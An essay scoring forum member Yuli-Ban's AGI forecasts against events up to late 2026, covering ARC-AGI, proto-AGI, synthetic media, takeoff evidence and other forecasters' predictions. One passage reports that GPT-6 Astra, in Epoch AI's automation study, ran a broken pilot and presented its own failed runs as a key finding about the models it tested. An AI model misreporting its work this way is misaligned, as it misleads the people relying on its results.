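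In March 2026, Funkervogt discussed ARC-AGI in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure reasoning. The best scores on the second version had reached 40–50% by December 2025, which Chollet attributed to companies trying to guess every possible puzzle in advance. Funkervogt expected the same to happen with the third version, after which Chollet would release a fourth. In a "bad timeline", this cycle would continue for 25 years.

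Yuli-Ban replied that the bad timeline happens if the field sticks to transformers "with no attempt to look for anything else". They suggested neurosymbolic designs, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and language models with tree search, which explores many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. They thought either could produce something far better after "a lot of reworking and retraining".

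Across the two posts, AGI could arrive by early 2028 if someone finds the right method soon, or might not arrive until about 2051 if nobody looks for one. Yuli-Ban gave no odds for either outcome. An outsider seems less likely to get there first than Yuli-Ban implied, because retraining large models is expensive and a major laboratory would be well placed to try tree search, which was already central to AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program.

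In late December 2025, an exchange in the same thread between Yuli-Ban and the forum's administrator, wjfox, included a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Yuli-Ban had said in 2022 that continual learning would need a new architecture. In the early 2026 post, Yuli-Ban called it one of the more important prerequisites for AGI, but also imagined a transformer that learns continually and still isn't AGI "for some inexplicable reason".

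Yuli-Ban thought people would probably call that machine AGI anyway, because nobody recognizes the transition until it is over. The history of helium supports Yuli-Ban's point, since physicists had been cooling it past the lambda point for decades before anyone identified superfluidity in the 1930s. This also makes the forecast hard to check. If people can mistake a near miss for AGI and fail to notice the real thing, they could argue for years about whether it arrived by 2028.

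### After the threshold

AGI could arrive suddenly and then improve slowly, or arrive gradually and then improve quickly. People often conflate the speed of arrival with the speed of improvement when they talk about takeoff. LessWrong's page on *AI Takeoff* covers only the improvement that follows AGI. Forecasters can also estimate the two separately. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automated coding and, separately, how fast takeoff will be. It places fully automated coding about three to five years later than its makers' previous model did.

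The helium comparison is only about how AGI arrives. Yuli-Ban's 2026 post discusses what happens next in one short passage, which distinguishes two kinds of superintelligence. Quantitative superintelligence is at or slightly above the human level but works at superhuman speed, while qualitative superintelligence is "an entirely alien brain". Yuli-Ban called superhuman speed "inevitable" because of how computers work, but did not estimate when qualitative superintelligence might follow.

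This makes it easier to defend their 2017 claim that superintelligence arrives at the same moment as strong general AI, because a human-level AI on fast hardware would be quantitatively superintelligent almost immediately. The old argument about an AI with millions of bodies also fits better here, since it was already about quantity.

In the 2026 post, Yuli-Ban doesn't take a side on whether the fast kind could quickly build the alien kind. An AI researcher that thought 50 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in about a week, and a company could run a great many of them, which is a strong reason to expect a fast takeoff. But laboratory experiments and chip factories don't speed up just because the researchers do, so much of that extra thinking time might be spent waiting for results. Yuli-Ban's 2023 view that AGI would need human help for several years suggests a slower takeoff,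 but their reason was a shortage of robots, which might not stop a machine from becoming more intelligent.

They have said more about who would be in charge. In a LessWrong post published between the coffee-table piece and the early 2026 post, they proposed "technism", an economic system in which "the means of production owns the means of production". They admitted that this would once have been nonsense, but thought AI had made it "completely plausible". In the 2026 post, they similarly warned executives, planners and asset managers that if AGI means no executive function needs a human any more, it can do their jobs too.

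## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Each forecast in the table has a date, a window and a test for success, all kept as close as possible to what Yuli-Ban seems to have meant at the time. A forecast is met if it came true within its window, missed if events have ruled it out, still open if there is time left, and too vague if fair-minded people could look at the same events and disagree about whether it came true. Forecasts marked "recalled" survive only in Yuli-Ban's later memory and deserve less weight because nobody can check the original wording.

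| Forecast | Made | Window | What counts as success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives together with strong general AI | February 2017 | Starts when AGI arrives | No gap between the two | Still open |
| First big public demonstrations of synthetic media | December 2017 (recalled 2023) | About the end of 2022 | Convincing generators that the public can see or use | Met |
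| GANs drive the change | December 2017 (recalled 2023) | To the end of 2022 | The leading generators are GANs | Missed |
| No such tool runs on a home computer | December 2017 (recalled 2023) | To the end of 2022 | None does | Missed |
| Films and 3D worlds don't take off before 2027 | December 2017 (recalled 2023) | To the end of 2026 | Unclear, because "take off" could mean many things | Too vague |
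| AI reliably makes any sort of media | December 2017 (recalled 2023) | End of 2027 to end of 2032 | Dependable results in every medium | Still open |
| In-between models that people keep calling AGI | 2017 or 2018 (recalled 2026) | The 2020s | Frequent claims of AGI about models that fall short of it | Met |
| Proto-AGI, loosely defined | May 2022 | May 2024 to May 2027 | About as general as Gato and much more capable | Met |
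| Proto-AGI, as Yuli-Ban defined it in 2026 | May 2022 | May 2024 to May 2027 | Every task in every job | Still open |
| General AI "within five years at most" | February 2023 | To February 2028 | Any intellectual task a person can do | Still open |
| AI cartoons match Pixar from the start | February 2023 | When AI first makes cartoons | No crude early stage | Missed |
| The imagination engine | February 2023 | To the end of 2029 | One program makes any film, album or game | Still open |
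| GPT-4 with agents feels like GPT-6 | August 2024 | None | Unclear, because no GPT-6 existed to compare it with | Too vague |
| A general-function model "could be built" | Early 2026 | To early 2028 | Every task in every job, with no human correcting errors | Still open |

Of the three forecasts that came true, two are recalled and the other depends on a loose definition.

### Synthetic media

The 2017 forecast did well on timing. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all reached the public during 2022, and ChatGPT followed on 30 November, within days of the five-year mark. But calling these the "first" big demonstrations is generous, because GPT-3 had been writing passable essays since 2020 and OpenAI had presented the original DALL-E in January 2021. If those count, the forecast was about two years too late.

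Yuli-Ban was wrong about the technology. The image generators of 2022 were diffusion models, which make a picture by removing random noise step by step, and ChatGPT is a transformer. Although the date was right, this error suggests that the five-year estimate was more a hunch about the pace of the field than a deduction from how the tools worked.

The desktop forecast, that none of the tools would run at home, was wrong. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, four months before the deadline, and ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card. In *Digital Molecular Assemblers*, Yuli-Ban treated the forecast as "perhaps" right, with Stable Diffusion as the one exception, but one exception is enough to make it false. StyleGAN, which made the anime faces in Yuli-Ban's own Reddit thread, could already run on a high-end gaming card in 2019.

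The Pixar forecast held up for about a month. In March 2023, ModelScope, one of the first text-to-video models open to the public, became famous for a grotesque clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. It took about two more years before Google's Veo 3 could make photorealistic clips with matching sound. Yuli-Ban was right, however, that cartoons and live action would arrive at about the same time.

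A clip of a few seconds is far short of the imagination engine, which should make a whole film or game on request. The Remote Labor Index gives one measure of the gap. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields that include video, animation, audio and 3D design, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. These figures combine all the fields, so the results for video alone might be better or worse. A working imagination engine would presumably score far higher than 15.8%, but the sixfold rise makes it hard to rule one out by the end of 2029.

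### The models that people kept calling AGI

This forecast was broadly right. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the newsletter Latent Space summarized the view of the company's president, Greg Brockman, as "AGI is here". In November, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI and "jagged AGI", meaning that it is brilliant at some things and oddly poor at others (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). "Every few weeks" is about right for 2026, though it would have been an exaggeration in 2021.

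The forecast also requires these models to fall short of AGI. If Brockman is right, at least one of the people claiming AGI was correct, and this part of the forecast was wrong.

### Proto-AGI by two definitions

By the loose definition, proto-AGI had arrived by 2025, and arguably by the start of the window in May 2024. The newsletter Understanding AI lists estimates by the evaluation group METR of the longest programming tasks that models can complete with a success rate of only 50%, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The length was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 4 minutes for GPT-4. It rose to 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Such models also write, interpret pictures and operate computers.

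Yuli-Ban wrote in 2026 that Gato was closer to proto-AGI than most of the leading models, perhaps partly because Gato could move a robot arm and most chatbots can't. But it seems fairest to judge the forecast by what it meant when they made it. A forum member in May 2022 who saw GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly have agreed that it was at least proto-AGI. The forecast therefore came true, but it deserves little credit, because the window was three years long and the test was easy.

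Yuli-Ban's 2026 definition of proto-AGI requires a system to do every task in every job. No system could do that when Yuli-Ban wrote, and the forecast window closes in May 2027. Yuli-Ban put one of their own successes in doubt by tightening the definition, although forecasters who want to look good usually loosen theirs afterwards. The forecast will probably fail under the strict definition, if only because "every job" includes plumbing and nursing, and five months is very little time to produce robots that can do both.

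### The 2026 criteria

Yuli-Ban complained that a human still had to point out coding models' mistakes. That has become much less true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that installs software, tests it and troubleshoots the problems it sees on the screen. In *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, Sobel (2026) reported that Anthropic's newer model solved 71% of 26 hard coding tasks on the first attempt, up from 53% for the previous version, largely because mid-run failures had almost disappeared.

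Results are worse on code that the models have never seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used ten tasks from the private code of real companies, such as getting billing or taxes right, and the best entrant, Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. Both tests are small and come from companies with a commercial interest. Together they suggest that agents now catch many of their own errors but still fail more often than not on tasks from an unfamiliar business with its own rules.

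The best test of Yuli-Ban's "chaos" comes from the research group Epoch AI, which gave AI models its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra carried on much like the robot arm that keeps grabbing at the air after the widget has fallen, and it also reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

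A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models tended to rely on their first attempts. In 2024 Yuli-Ban had blamed this on users who gave AI no chance to revise, but these models could revise their work and often didn't.

AI has done better in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions about the equations of fluid flow. A model that can do this is reasoning far beyond anything it could have copied. But a proof is unusually easy to verify because a computer can check every step, and no such checker exists for a cluttered chart or a badly planned experiment. AI has become superhuman at some mathematics before it can reliably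 do an office job, which counts against Yuli-Ban's 2017 idea that superintelligence arrives at the same moment as human-level AI.

Another result weakens their claim that current AI can't cope with surprises. Within months of their exchange with Funkervogt about ARC-AGI, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the third version of the test and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said the model had also become more efficient at learning how to explore unfamiliar environments. But a high score doesn't rule out Funkervogt's suspicion that companies would prepare their models for the puzzles.

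There is less evidence on continual learning. jessicata, a LessWrong user who collects and scores AI predictions every year, included one forecaster's estimate of about 75% odds that a small, constantly learning model would be as good as GPT-4 by 1 February 2026. Shortly before the deadline, the forecaster pointed to promising papers but was unsure whether the most relevant method would work at that scale. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer still described making a model as two stages of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That sounds like the "trained once" pattern Yuli-Ban objected to in 2022, although a company could add learning after release without changing either stage. Sholto Douglas's forecast of a satisfying solution in 2026 then had less than a month left.

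So far, tasks have crossed the abrupt threshold in Yuli-Ban's forecasts one at a time. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow as AI reaches human quality on each. The change may well feel abrupt to the person who used to make the charts, but chart-making is only one of the organization's many tasks.

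### Is a takeoff under way?

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. "Loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI has published this figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, using its own code as the unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

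This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026. It doesn't follow that AI as a whole became seven times faster at improving, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a neat example. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise noticed little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. So the slow part of the curve hides much of the progress people actually saw, and the bend in it exaggerates the change. (It also counts against Yuli-Ban's 2022 remark that scale was all the field needed, at least for those three years.)

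The bend may also have a mundane explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of ordinary human research took effect at once. If so, the curve is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten out. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI's sample of unseen text was small.

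Broader measures show a milder acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of its four measures, starting around when reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If AI were speeding up its own development, the second doubling should have built on the first, making the leading models improve four times as fast. Instead, each company seems to have had a single doubling, perhaps from the same technique.

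A fast takeoff would need recursive self-improvement. METR looked for signs of it from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the confidential evidence was ambiguous, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter either. All of this concerns the run-up to AGI, and Yuli-Ban's forecasts about what follows remain untested.

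### What other people expected

In 2022 the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2059, and a year later the date was 2047. Yuli-Ban's February 2023 forecast put general AI no later than 2028. Nobody knows yet which is closer, but Yuli-Ban, an amateur who thought the field was moving fast, did better on near-term progress than the typical expert. In 2022 the researchers didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

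Forecasts on Metaculus also moved earlier. In 2020 its users put AGI about 50 years away, but by December 2024 they gave it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Their question is harder than Yuli-Ban's tests because it requires some robotics, but easier because it doesn't require the ability to do long projects. They also made these forecasts before any of the 2026 models came out. Still, they were far more cautious than Yuli-Ban, who in 2023 had called 2028 the latest likely date.

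Optimistic forecasts have also failed. jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 in the collection overestimated AI, and warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's "o-series" would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. It did not, but another OpenAI system solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, about nine months after the deadline. Another forecaster saw "zero chance" that AGI would fail to arrive by the end of 2026, and defined it as AI capable of doing all jobs. Yuli-Ban's strict test is almost exactly the same, but they more wisely gave themselves until 2028.

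### Starspawn0's list

The most detailed set of predictions posted under Yuli-Ban's name is Starspawn0's. Yuli-Ban posted the list, which covers 2025 and 2030, in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* on 11 May 2022. It opens with the label "Starspawn0:", which also appears where another member quotes the post. Another copy of the thread omits the label, so anyone scoring the predictions from that copy would wrongly attribute them to Yuli-Ban.

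Starspawn0 expected AI to do "a pretty good job" at competition mathematics between about 2024 and 2029. The forecast came true early in that period. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

They also thought that by about 2025 most people would be unable to tell, in a 15-minute conversation, that they were talking to a computer. This was at least nearly right. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. But the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a character, and people might have recognized it as an AI if they'd had 15 minutes.

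Starspawn0 expected Teslas to be able to drive themselves in most areas by 2025, but at the end of that year customers still had to supervise them. Starspawn0 had made the forecast conditional on Andrej Karpathy staying at Tesla, and Karpathy left two months later, so the miss counts less against the forecast.

They were also wrong to think that the public probably wouldn't be able to buy the conversational systems of 2025. Anyone could pay to use GPT-4.5 that year. Starspawn0 had spent years watching companies leave impressive research unreleased, and didn't foresee how hard they would compete to sell it.
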